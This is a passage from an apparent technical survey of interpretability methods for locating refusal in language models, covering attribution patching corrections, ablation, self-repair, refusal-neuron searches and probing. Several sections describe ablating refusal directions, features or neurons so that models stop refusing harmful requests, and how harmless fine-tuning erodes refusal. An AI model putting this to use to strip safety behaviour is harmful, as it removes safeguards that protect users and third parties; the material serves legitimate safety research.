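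Kramár and colleagues fix this by recalculating the attention weights exactly with the new query or key and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example, this gives the correct change in weight from either starting run. Applying the fix to all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes, and it greatly reduced the number of missed sites in a 12-billion-parameter model. Scoring only the outputs of heads avoids the problem within each head, but the gradients still pass through the softmax in later heads.

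### Effects that cancel

A site's direct effect on the output can have the opposite sign to its effect through later layers, and a modest error in estimating one of them can then hide the site. For example, a head might raise the refusal score by 3 directly and lower it by 2.5 through a later layer, for a true effect of 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 20%, it gives −3 instead of −2.5, and the head's total score is zero.

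To find such sites, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. They add up the absolute values of the estimates and divide by one less than the number of layers. In a 12-layer model, blocking the layer that carries the head's indirect effect gives an estimate of 3. Blocking any other layer gives 0, so the score is 3/11, or about 0.27. This is still too low, but the head no longer disappears from the ranking. The method needs an extra backward pass per layer, or 32 for Llama-3.1-8B.

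The two fixes together make up a method called AtP\*. The researchers also propose a check for sites that it still misses. They set aside the highest-scoring sites and run activation patching on random groups of the rest. If no group has much effect, they can put a statistical limit on how large any missed effect is likely to be.

### Curvature in the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang found that correcting the gradient estimate for a neuron using the curvature of its own activation function, the nonlinear function that produces its output, made the estimate worse. The corrected estimates had errors of more than 750%. In three model families, the curvature of the final score as the neuron's input changed was 2 to 66 times that of the activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Most of the curvature arises in later layers, where the change passes through more attention,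 normalisation and feed-forward steps.

Zhang and Wang therefore add the next term of the Taylor expansion. If a is the activation in the starting run and δ is the change needed to reach the activation from the other run, then:

$$F(a+\delta) - F(a) = \nabla_a F \cdot \delta \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta \;+\; \Phi(\delta)$$

The left side is the effect that activation patching measures, and the first term on the right is the attribution patching estimate. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives, and the term containing it corrects for the change in the gradient between a and a + δ. The remainder, Φ, has an upper limit that grows with the cube of the size of δ.

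For a vector of 4,096 numbers, H would have nearly 17 million entries, but the correction needs only the product of H and δ, which a second backward pass can calculate without writing out H. On Pythia-410M, a small base model, this raised the time for all components from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds per prompt. One calculation can cover many sites, although each site's result then includes some interaction with the others.

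The same quantities give a reliability score:

$$R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\nabla_a F \cdot \delta|}$$

R is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. When R is close to 0, the slope barely changes and attribution patching is probably accurate. When R is around 1, the error may be as large as the estimate. Calculating R doesn't require any activation patching.

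If δ doubles in length, the original estimate doubles but the correction quadruples, so R doubles. This is one reason results from single-token changes may not apply to refusal. Prompts that differ in many words may produce larger activation differences, which would make the straight-line estimate less reliable.

### The example neuron again

For F(a) = 6(1 − e^(−a)), the gradient at 0 is 6 and the second derivative is −6. Suppose the activation rises from 0 to only 0.5. Attribution patching estimates the change in F as 6 × 0.5 = 3. The second-order correction is ½ × (−6) × 0.5² = −0.75, so R is 0.75/3 = 0.25 and the corrected estimate is 2.25. The true change is 2.36.

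For the full rise from 0 to 2, attribution patching gives 12 and the correction is −12, so R is 1 and the corrected estimate is 0. That would suggest that the neuron doesn't matter. Zhang and Wang handle such cases by splitting the change into equal sub-steps. They calculate a new gradient and a new correction at the start of each sub-step, then add up the corrected estimates. Four sub-steps give 4.94, against a true change of 5.19. The upper limit on the remaining error is inversely proportional to the square of the number of sub-steps, so doubling the number cuts the limit to a quarter.

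| Change in activation | Attribution patching | R | One correction | Four sub-steps | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 3.00 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.35 | 2.36 |
| 0 to 2 | 12.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4.94 | 5.19 |
| 2 to 0 | −1.62 | 1.00 | −3.25 | −5.00 | −5.19 |

R indicates that an estimate may be wrong, but not by how much. It equals 1 whether the full change starts from the harmless prompt or the harmful one, but the actual error is 57% of the estimate in the first case and 219% in the second.

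The multi-step method isn't always the most efficient choice either. Its four sub-steps took eight backward passes here, while integrated gradients with four midpoints took four passes and came closer, at 5.13.

### How much the correction helps

Zhang and Wang tested their correction on models with up to 9 billion parameters. They took the five components with the largest real effects on each prompt and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of real effects. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B.

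| Task | Prompts | Attribution patching | One correction | Five sub-steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 50 | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Greater-Than | 200 | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Factual recall | 55 | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The correction removed most of the error on IOI and Greater-Than but hardly any on factual recall. Integrated gradients also helped little on factual recall. On Pythia-410M, using ten steps for each component left an error of 63.9%, compared with 68.7% for attribution patching. The model's response to these patches may change too abruptly for ten steps to capture. The factual prompts differed by a random replacement token, which could cause abrupt changes, but the Greater-Than prompts also differed this way, and the correction worked well on them. It is unclear which of these tasks refusal most resembles.

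A single correction can also increase the error, as it did on IOI in Pythia-410M, from 22.3% to 47.5%, because the changes in activation were too large for one step. Using five sub-steps reduced the error to 18.0%. Anyone who applies the correction to refusal should therefore check that adding sub-steps doesn't change the answer much.

The error of attribution patching depends heavily on the kind of site. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 4.1% for attention heads but 45.4% for the residual stream. For neurons, it was 35.2% at the input to the activation function and 4.3% at the output. One correction lowered the errors for heads, the residual stream and neuron inputs by about two-thirds or more, but did little for neuron outputs, whose effects were already close to linear. A gradient ranking of heads may therefore be more reliable than one of whole layers in the same model.

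The choice of score seems to matter less. In a test on neurons in one layer, the error was 33.3% for a single logit, 38.9% for a difference between logits and 40.9% for a log-probability, with overlapping confidence intervals. The higher error for the log-probability makes sense because it adds the curvature of the final softmax.

Most of these tests changed one token or swapped names, but Zhang and Wang also replaced one landmark with another in factual prompts, which changed several tokens at once. A single correction cut the average error by 54% in GPT-2 and 59% in Pythia-410M. It may also help with refusal, where prompts also differ in meaning and at several positions, but both models are small and have no safety training.

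### Finding the unreliable scores

To test R as a detector, Zhang and Wang calculated it for 3,600 measurements on heads and neurons in Pythia-410M and flagged those with an R above 0.3. This caught 89% of the cases in which attribution patching was off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged cases had errors that large. Out of every 1,000 cases, the detector would flag 400, of which about 144 would have large errors, and it would miss another 18 or so.

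This is acceptable for a first filter, since a false alarm only adds some computation. The detector also worked much better on components with larger effects. Its AUROC was 0.70 overall, but above 0.97 when the quarter of components with the smallest effects was excluded.

In GPT-2, activation patching ranked a head that detects repeated names 7th of 144 on IOI. Attribution patching ranked it 27th because it estimated the head's effect at 0.174 instead of 0.765. A researcher who used the gradient to choose 20 heads for closer testing would have missed it. The head's R was 1.32, well above the threshold. One correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, which would have put the head among the 20.

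The correction changed overall rankings much less. Zhang and Wang measured agreement with activation patching using Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Attribution patching scored between 0.35 and 0.72, and a single correction never raised this by more than 0.015. The gains were among heads near the cut-off for a shortlist. On the Greater-Than task in GPT-2, attribution patching found 70.1% of the top five heads on average, and the version with five sub-steps found 83.2%.

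### Other ways to correct the scores

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient. During the backward pass, it treats some quantities as fixed, including the attention weights and the number that a normalisation step divides by. For a curved activation function, it uses the ratio of output to input instead of the slope at that point. If we applied the same rule to the example neuron on the harmful prompt, we would use F(2)/2 = 2.59 instead of the gradient of 0.81. Multiplying by the change of 2 gives 5.19, which is exactly right because the harmless activation is 0. If the harmless activation were 1, the rule would give 2.59, but the true change would be 1.40.

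The method takes no more passes than attribution patching, and its scores can match activation patching much more closely. For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large on IOI, the correlation with activation patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956. The gains for attention outputs were smaller. Researchers have to choose suitable rules for each model design. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested only tasks with single-token answers.

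*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem in attention. Suppose a head reads two words that both signal harm. If one gets less weight, the softmax gives more to the other, and the head's output barely changes. The gradient is then close to zero for both words, even though the head depends on them together. The paper's method, GIM, adjusts the gradients through the softmax, holds normalisation fixed and rescales the gradients. The researchers report strong results on finding circuits but say they don't yet have a full theory of why each change helps.

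GIM did badly when Zhang and Wang compared it with activation patching one component at a time. Its error on IOI in Llama-3.1-8B was 30.6%, against 19.8% for ordinary attribution patching, and it was significantly worse on 12 of 13 tasks. This may be because the methods are meant to measure different things. Patching the attention to one of the two words would also show little effect, since attention to the other word would compensate. A method that credits both words should give different results from single-component patching in such cases, and its ranking may still be useful to someone looking for a whole circuit.

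A more direct approach is to measure some of the errors. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Wang and Minxing Zheng do this with a method called Guided-AP. Because the errors of many neurons have the same sign on a single prompt, they run activation patching on 64 neurons with small and large gradient scores and calculate the median error. They use the exact results for the neurons they patch and add the median error to the estimates for the rest. They make another 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest scores.

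When the team calculated the median from the highest-scoring neurons instead, the correction made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings, because those neurons were not typical of the rest.

The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons in each layer. The error is the sum of all the errors in a layer as a percentage of the sum of all the real effects, so the figures aren't comparable with those for the top five components.

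| Method | IOI error | IOI seconds per layer | Factual recall error | Factual recall seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 | 1.83% | 0.3 |
| Activation patching of the highest-scoring neurons only | 1.29% | 2.6 | 1.73% | 1.3 |
| One second-order correction, 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 | 1.76% | 18.7 |
| Second-order correction with four sub-steps, 256 neurons | 1.31% | 131.5 | 1.76% | 131.6 |
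| Integrated gradients with four steps, 256 neurons | 1.31% | 73.8 | 1.76% | 73.3 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 | 1.23% | 1.3 |
| Activation patching of every neuron | 0% | 125.2 | 0% | 53.4 |

Guided-AP had the lowest error of the approximate methods and took only a few seconds. The second-order correction seems much less worthwhile here than in Zhang and Wang's earlier paper. With four sub-steps, correcting 256 neurons took longer than running activation patching on all 14,336. Activation patching is easy to run in large batches, so counting passes can overstate how long it takes. For a single layer and a small set of refusal prompts, a researcher may be able to use it instead of the approximations.

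Guided-AP mainly improves estimates of effect size. It found almost all of the ten most important neurons, but so did the simpler strategy of patching the highest-scoring neurons. Guided-AP would therefore help more in a study that measures how much each site contributes than in one that only identifies the most important sites.

The team also tried to learn each component's typical error from 50 prompts and use it to correct the component's estimated average effect over new prompts. This reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% on factual recall but increased it by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The team suspects the correction failed on IOI because they had measured components mainly on prompts with large gradient scores, which biased their estimate of the typical error. A correction learned from one kind of harmful request could likewise make the estimates worse for another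 kind.

### Variation across prompts, methods and models

Even without a consistent bias, scores can vary with the choice of prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Peyrard and Portet used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients to find important edges repeatedly on resampled data. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.89 for IOI in GPT-2 but 0.64 for Greater-Than in Llama-3.2-1B. If each list had 100 edges, two lists would share about 94 edges at 0.89 and 78 at 0.64.

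The Llama circuits differed but reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, so a good result from one circuit doesn't show that another search would find the same edges. The researchers also compared edge attribution patching with exact ablation of the edges. The gradient scores varied more relative to their average size, so the approximation itself adds some instability. A study of refusal could check for this by repeating the ranking on resampled contrast pairs and reporting how often each site is selected.

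Switching to another gradient method can change the list far more than switching prompts. Li and Subramani ranked heads and feed-forward blocks with both integrated gradients and RelP, and the average rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.36. The two methods' lists for the same task overlapped less (Jaccard index 0.23) than the lists from integrated gradients for two different tasks (0.56). If the same holds for refusal, two studies could report different "refusal heads" in one model only because they used different formulas.

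Reliability also varies between models. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that control robots using camera images and written instructions. They altered the instructions, for example by replacing words with synonyms or swapping "left" and "right". They then compared attribution patching with activation patching in the layers that generate movements. The correlation between the two methods was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

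The models differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show which feature of π0.5 causes the problem. They also produce movements instead of words, and the score was a prediction error rather than a difference between logits, so the exact figures are weak evidence about chat models. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a gradient method validated on one chat model will work on another. A researcher can check whether it does by running activation patching on a sample of sites in the new model, including some with low gradient scores.

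In π0.5, attribution patching sometimes got the sign of an effect wrong as well as its size. When Wulff and Cangelosi swapped directions in the instructions, attribution patching predicted small positive effects in several layers where activation patching found strongly negative ones. Leaving out these instructions raised the rank correlation only from 0.10 to 0.25, so they explain just part of the disagreement.

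## Checking a location by patching and ablation

Gradient scores can narrow thousands of heads and neurons to a few dozen, which researchers can then test by activation patching or ablation. Researchers often use these two methods as the standard for judging gradient scores, but their results depend on the prompt, what replaces the original activation, and whether other parts of the model can do the same job.

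### Patching towards refusal and away from it

With a contrast pair, a researcher can patch in two directions. To patch towards refusal, they run the model on the harmless prompt and insert a site's activation from the harmful one. If the refusal score rises to its level on the harmful prompt, that activation is enough to restore refusal. Patching away from refusal inserts the harmless activation into a run on the harmful prompt. If the score falls, refusal on that prompt depends on the site. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the first direction denoising and the second noising, and warn that they can give very different results.

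Patching activations into the harmless run can give different results from patching them into the harmful run, as a small logic circuit shows. Suppose a model refuses only when one head detects a dangerous subject and another detects a request for instructions. Inserting one head's harmful activation into the harmless run doesn't cause a refusal, because the other condition is still missing, but replacing either head's activation in the harmful run with its harmless one stops the refusal. If either head were enough on its own, inserting one harmful activation would cause a refusal, and replacing one would not stop it.

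A site can also be sufficient to restore refusal without helping to detect that a request is harmful. In another of their examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into the answer. Patching only the neuron restores the answer, because its activation already reflects what the head did in the other run. For the same reason, patching the whole residual stream near the end of the model will almost always restore refusal, regardless of where the model detected the harm.

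Patching results also depend on how the researcher produces the second run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared replacing key words with similar ones and adding random noise to the original words' embeddings. In factual recall, the peak effect in the feed-forward layers was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. In IOI, the two methods identified different heads.

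Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise disrupts the mechanism they were trying to study. On normal indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, the attention heads that copy the answer gave the correct name an average weight of 0.58. After a word replacement, they attended to the new correct name in the same way, but after noise they gave the two names weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Patching the heads that direct this attention restored the full logit difference after a replacement, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend word replacement. For refusal, this favours closely matched pairs, such as the bomb and cake prompts.

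They also advise against using probabilities as the score. After the word replacement in IOI, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so patching could lower it by no more than 0.03 on average. The test missed one of two heads known to work against the correct answer. A model is similarly unlikely to refuse a harmless prompt, so patching towards refusal with a probability score could miss sites that suppress refusal.

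### What replaces the activation

In ablation, the researcher chooses the replacement value directly. If a is a site's activation, ā is its average over some set of prompts and r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the three common choices are:

$$a_{\text{zero}} = 0, \qquad a_{\text{mean}} = \bar{a}, \qquad a_{\text{dir}} = a - (a \cdot r)\,r$$

Zero ablation removes everything the site contributes, including information unrelated to refusal. Mean ablation keeps the site's average contribution across prompts. Directional ablation, which Arditi and colleagues used, removes only the activation's component along the refusal direction.

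These choices can give very different measurements of the same head. Suppose a head's output has a component of 8 along the refusal direction on a harmful prompt and 5 on its harmless counterpart, and each unit adds 1 to the refusal score. The last column of the table uses a scale from *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), where 1 is the normal activation, 0 is halfway between the two prompts' activations, and −1 is the other prompt's activation.

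| Intervention on the harmful run | New component | Change in refusal score | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean of harmful and harmless prompts in equal numbers | 6.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Mean of harmless prompts, or patching from the harmless prompt | 5 | −3 | −1 |
| Zero or directional ablation | 0 | −8 | −4.3 |

The head contributes 8 points to the refusal score, but only 3 of them distinguish the harmful prompt from the harmless one. A researcher who wants to know why the model refused one prompt and answered the other should report those 3 points. Zero ablation would measure all 8 and make the head look almost three times as important.

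All three replacements can put the model in a state it never enters in normal use. An average can be as unusual as zero. A neuron that is at 0 on half of the prompts and at 10 on the other half never takes its mean value of 5. Directional ablation leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, but in the example it sets the head's component to 0, well below its value of 5 on the harmless prompt.

If patching or ablation stops the later layers from working properly, the refusal score can fall even though the model is no more willing to answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a logit difference can give a false positive when a patch damages the model. A model that can no longer predict text gives similar logits to "Sorry" and "Sure", so a refusal score of 8 would drop to around 0, as it would if the model had become willing to answer.

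In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. They removed the 500 directions at one layer that best separated harmful from safe text. Refusals fell by 27 percentage points, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose almost twelvefold. Removing 500 random directions cut refusals by 12 percentage points.

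A first-token refusal score alone cannot show whether ablation has damaged the model's ability to generate text. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes ablating attention heads that work against refusal in reasoning models. The researchers ablated up to 10% of the heads when measuring the refusal score, but no more than 3% when generating replies, because larger ablations could make the text collapse.

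Even a patch that leaves the text fluent may work in an unexpected way. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites a study in which patching part of an activation changed a model's behaviour by activating a normally dormant pathway. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), other researchers dispute how common this is.

### When two parts do the same job

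Redundancy can mislead a researcher even when every measurement is exact. Suppose two parts of a model detect harm, with activations a and b, and either is enough to trigger a full refusal:

$$F(a, b) = 6 \cdot \min(1,\; a + b)$$

Activations a and b are both 1 on the harmful prompt and 0 on the harmless one, so the refusal scores are 6 and 0 respectively. Removing either a or b from the harmful run lowers a + b from 2 to 1 but leaves the score at 6, while removing both lowers the score to 0. In the harmless run, adding either one raises the score from 0 to 6, and adding the other as well changes nothing.

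| Test | Part a | Part b | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing from the harmful run | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Adding to the harmless run | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| Attribution patching, gradient from the harmful run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution patching, gradient from the harmless run | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients, whole input moved | 3 | 3 | 6 |

If either of two parts can produce refusal without the other, removing only one at a time would make both seem unimportant. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that every single patch can be enough to change a decision even though no single ablation is.

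In the harmful run, attribution patching correctly predicts that removing either part alone will do nothing. A researcher who checked the zero scores by ablating one part at a time would find perfect agreement and could wrongly drop both parts from the shortlist. Integrated gradients does better when the whole input moves from one prompt to the other. The slope for each part is 6 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so each part scores 3 and the total is correct.

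Testing every pair of sites would reveal this kind of redundancy, but it takes far too many runs. The 1,188 heads and feed-forward blocks of Qwen3-4B form about 705,000 pairs. Testing pairs could also miss backups that appear only after three or more sites are ablated.

### Backups and counterweights

Ablating an important part of a real model often has less effect than expected. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that after one attention layer was ablated, another layer compensated, which researchers call self-repair. The repair is usually incomplete (Heimersheim and Nanda cite about 70% from the Hydra work), so ablating an important site should usually still show some effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also reports partial repair after individual heads were ablated in a small base model.

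The best-documented backups are in GPT-2's IOI circuit. Three heads do most of the copying of the correct name, but ablating all three lowers the logit difference from 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight other heads take over. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, tested whether a search could find these eight. They measured the effect of ablating each remaining head with the three main heads intact and with them ablated, then ranked the heads by how much the effect grew.

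This ranking found the backups with an AUROC of 0.941. The best gradient score from the intact model, a version of AtP\*, reached 0.665. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component. But when they calculated AtP\* scores before and after removing the main heads, the change in scores found the backups with an AUROC of 0.938. Gradients can therefore find backups if the researcher recalculates them after the ablation.

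Gong and colleagues also checked whether the result depended on which heads they removed. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 closest to the main heads in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. Removing these sets instead gave an average AUROC of 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

Ahmad and colleagues think that much of what looks like a backup switching on is a drop in opposition from later components. They studied how four chat models judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect, and many later components counteracted them in the normal run. When the researchers weakened the main neurons' signal in steps, this opposition shrank in proportion. Of the 81 later components they tested, 52 behaved this way and 16 reinforced the main signal.

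For example, a head might add 4 to the refusal score while a later neuron acts as a counterweight, subtracting a quarter of whatever the head adds, so together they contribute 3. Ablating the head then lowers the score by 3 instead of 4, which looks like partial repair, although no backup has switched on. A researcher can tell the two cases apart by ablating the later neuron in the intact model. This raises the score by 1 if the neuron is a counterweight and changes nothing if it is a dormant backup.

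Both mechanisms probably exist. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the IOI circuit to two heads that normally make the correct answer less likely, which leaves much of it to other components. Neither set of experiments tested refusal.

### Evidence of redundancy in refusal

A replication of Arditi and colleagues' experiment on Llama-3.1-8B gave each layer its own refusal direction. Removing these directions at every layer stopped nearly all refusals and brought the average refusal score to −0.98. Skipping the layer whose direction works best on its own gave almost the same score, −0.96. All the layers share one residual stream, so removing a similar direction one layer later also removes much of what the skipped layer wrote. The model may also compute refusal redundantly across its layers, but the experiment shows only that a researcher doesn't have to intervene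 at that layer, not that the model could refuse without it.

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I’m Sorry, I Can’t*, looked for dormant parts directly. They used sparse autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to search for sets of features whose joint ablation stopped the models from refusing. In these sets, 77 of the 110 features in Llama and 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma had an activation of zero on the prompts for which they seemed to matter.

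Ablating an inactive feature does nothing unless something else has turned it on. But when Prakash and colleagues left the inactive features out, the number of harmful prompts (out of 861) on which ablation stopped refusal fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. They conclude that suppressing the active features turns on inactive ones that support refusal. Ablating equal numbers of random active features stopped refusal on no prompts in Llama and five in Gemma.

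In Llama, about 74% of the dormant features became active on system tokens after the ablation, nearly always on the beginning-of-text token. That token comes before the request, so activations there can't depend on what the request says. A feature that switches on there may do so as a side effect of pushing the model into an unusual state, rather than because it is a spare detector of harm.

The case is stronger in Gemma, where the dormant features activated on many different tokens. When Prakash and colleagues amplified these features on harmless requests, Gemma described meditation as harmful or refused to discuss it. The same test in Llama produced no clear refusals.

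### A search with controls

Li and colleagues designed their search for refusal neurons to account for both self-repair and chance findings. They studied ten vision-language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, using 900 harmful and 900 safe text queries. To narrow down roughly a million neurons, they trained probes to separate harmful queries that the model refused from safe queries that it answered. This left about 2,000 candidates per model, of which they tested up to 500 by patching.

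The researchers set each candidate neuron's activation to its average on safe queries and measured the change in refusal over 250 harmful queries. They scored refusal as the total probability of the tokens that open 17 common refusal phrases. They avoided zero ablation because it can produce effects unrelated to safety. When they patched single neurons, the length of the residual stream vector changed by less than 0.5% on average in every model, and by about 5% at most. These figures don't cover the later step of ablating dozens of neurons together.

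Almost any change to a model moves its output slightly, so Li and colleagues also patched 300 control neurons in the same way. They drew the controls from outside the candidate pool and spread them across the layers in proportion to the candidates. If d is a candidate's average effect, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the controls' effects, the test statistic is:

$$Z = \frac{d - \mu}{\sigma}$$

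They converted Z into a p-value, the chance of an effect at least that large if the candidate were no different from a control. With 500 candidates, an ordinary 5% threshold would confirm about 25 neurons even if none mattered. Li and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the confirmed neurons. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which:

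$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

The k neurons with the smallest p-values then pass. Here α is 0.05 and m is up to 500. If 76 neurons pass, the cutoff is 0.0076, or an effect about 2.4 standard deviations above the average control. If only one passes, its p-value must be below 0.0001. The researchers also required the patch to lower refusal and the probe to agree on the direction of the effect.

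They then fixed all the confirmed neurons at their safe averages and repeated the search with new probes and controls to expose backups, for three rounds in total. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rounds confirmed 76, 22 and 7 neurons. Across the ten models, the first round found only 38% to 78% of the final set. The counts didn't always shrink with each round. Gemma-4-31B had 64, 29 and 30, so a fourth round might have found more.

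The final sets had 48 to 130 neurons, around 0.01% of all neurons or less. Ablating them lowered refusal by 9 to 33 percentage points on held-out queries from the same sources and by 2 to 21 points on a separate set of harmful queries. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge full replies, which matters because in some models the ablation changed the wording of refusals more than the decision to refuse. The models' general abilities barely changed, with scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, moving by at most 0.3 points in the seven models they checked.

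The same search on harmful images with a neutral question shows why the separate test set was necessary. It found at most nine neurons per model, and only one in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Ablating that neuron cut refusals by 40 points on held-out images from the search data but did not reduce them on images from other sources.

The comparison would be stronger if the candidates' and controls' activations were changed by equal amounts. The candidates were the neurons whose activations differed most between harmful and safe queries, relative to their normal variation, so setting neurons to their safe average probably changed the candidates more than the controls. The p-values also assume that the controls' effects follow a normal distribution. With 300 controls, that assumption is hard to check for p-values much below 1 in 300.

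Neurons found in later rounds aren't necessarily backups either. Each round tested a limited number of candidates, so removing the confirmed neurons from the list made room for untested ones. Repeating the search with the first set left off the list but not silenced would show how many of the later neurons were missed earlier only because the list was full.

### Several methods in sequence

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a gradient measure, a readout of the residual stream and patching to explain why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal. They trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B until it answered none of the harmful requests in a benchmark. After further training on 100 ordinary instructions, it answered 59.6% of the harmful requests.

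The gradient measure tracked how sensitive the probability of a refusal was to small changes in each block of weights. This sensitivity fell during the fine-tuning over most of the middle layers. It rose 11.2-fold in the final layer's feed-forward output weights, compared with 1.2-fold in a control experiment on science questions. The rise pointed to the end of the model, but the gradient measure couldn't show what happened to refusal there.

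Guo and colleagues then converted the residual stream at each layer into logits. In the fine-tuned model, the logits for refusal tokens still rose through the middle and late layers, but those for compliant tokens rose earlier and ended higher. The refusal signal was still present, but something in the late layers overrode it.

A causal test patched activations between the safe model and the fine-tuned one while both read the same prompt, which avoids having to match harmful prompts with harmless ones. Patching the safe model's final-layer activation into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the difference in refusal score. The reverse patch made the safe model's refusal score negative.

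The 96.9% figure is not very informative, because little computation remains after the last layer. Copying the residual stream at that point would transfer nearly the whole score between almost any two versions of a model. The smaller effects of patching earlier layers are more useful. Those patches gave the fine-tuned model a state that would have led the safe model to refuse, but its remaining layers still moved it towards compliance. To show that the final layer itself contributes to this shift, the researchers would have to patch only what that layer adds to the stream.

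Guo and colleagues also tested whether refusal was easy to recover. Starting the reply with a phrase like "I'm sorry" cut the share of harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1%. They take this as a sign that the model still represents harm internally, but Qi and colleagues saw a similar drop in a base model with no safety training. Guo and colleagues also found that training on ten safety examples brought the rate back to zero. A comparison with a model that had never learned to refuse would strengthen this evidence.

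### Controls for testing a shortlist

The table lists five controls for a study that claims to have located refusal. Nineteen sets of random sites are enough for a simple test at the 5% level, because a shortlist no better than chance would beat all 19 only one time in 20.

| Control | What to do | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Random sites | Make changes of the same size at the same number of random sites in the same layers | Any change that large lowers refusal |
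| Both patching directions | Patch towards refusal on harmless prompts and away from it on harmful ones | The site has a substitute, or works only together with another site |
| Joint removal | Ablate the whole shortlist at once, then score the remaining sites again | Backups hide the effect of single ablations |
| Harmless prompts | Apply the same ablation to ordinary requests and measure perplexity and general skills | The ablation damages the model as a whole |
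| Full generated replies | Judge complete replies, including replies to harmful prompts from new sources | Only the first word changed, the text collapsed, or the effect is limited to the original prompts |

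## What probes show, by layer and token position

Unlike patching and ablation, probing only reads a model's activations, so researchers can train a probe for every layer and token position with little compute. A high probe score can come from the wording of the prompts or from information that has no effect on the reply, so the site with the highest score may not be where refusal happens.

### How to train and score a probe

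The researcher runs the model on a few hundred labelled prompts and saves the activation h at one site. The label can record either whether the request is harmful or whether the model refused it. Logistic regression, a common choice of probe, then finds the weights w and the offset b that best predict the label:

$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b, \qquad P(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(h)}}$$

If the score s is positive, the probe classifies the prompt as harmful. Repeating this at every layer and token position gives a map of scores. Some researchers use the refusal direction as the weight vector w instead of training the probe.

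Probes have to be tested on prompts they weren't trained on. With 4,096 numbers per activation, a linear probe can perfectly fit almost any set of labels on 500 training prompts, even random labels.

Accuracy is the share of test prompts that the probe classifies correctly with a threshold at zero. AUROC depends only on how the prompts rank by score. Suppose four harmful prompts score 3, 2, 1 and −1, and four harmless ones score 0.5, −2, −3 and −4. Accuracy is 75%, because one prompt in each group is on the wrong side of zero. AUROC is 0.94, because the harmful prompt scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairs. If every score on a new dataset is 4 points lower, the AUROC is still 0.94, but the probe now classifies all the harmful prompts as harmless.

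A control task, introduced by Hewitt and Liang in 2019, checks whether a probe is simply good at memorising. The researcher keeps the activations, gives each word an arbitrary label, and trains the same kind of probe to predict those labels. If accuracy is nearly as high as on the real task, the real-task accuracy is weak evidence of what the model represents. A simpler check compares the result with a random control. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical errors, reports 51.5% accuracy at telling apart three kinds of failure in Llama-3.1-8B, against 34.6% for a random control.

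Neither check can reveal a probe that relies on real differences in vocabulary between harmful and harmless prompts. That requires changing the prompts.

### Probes that learn wording instead of harmfulness

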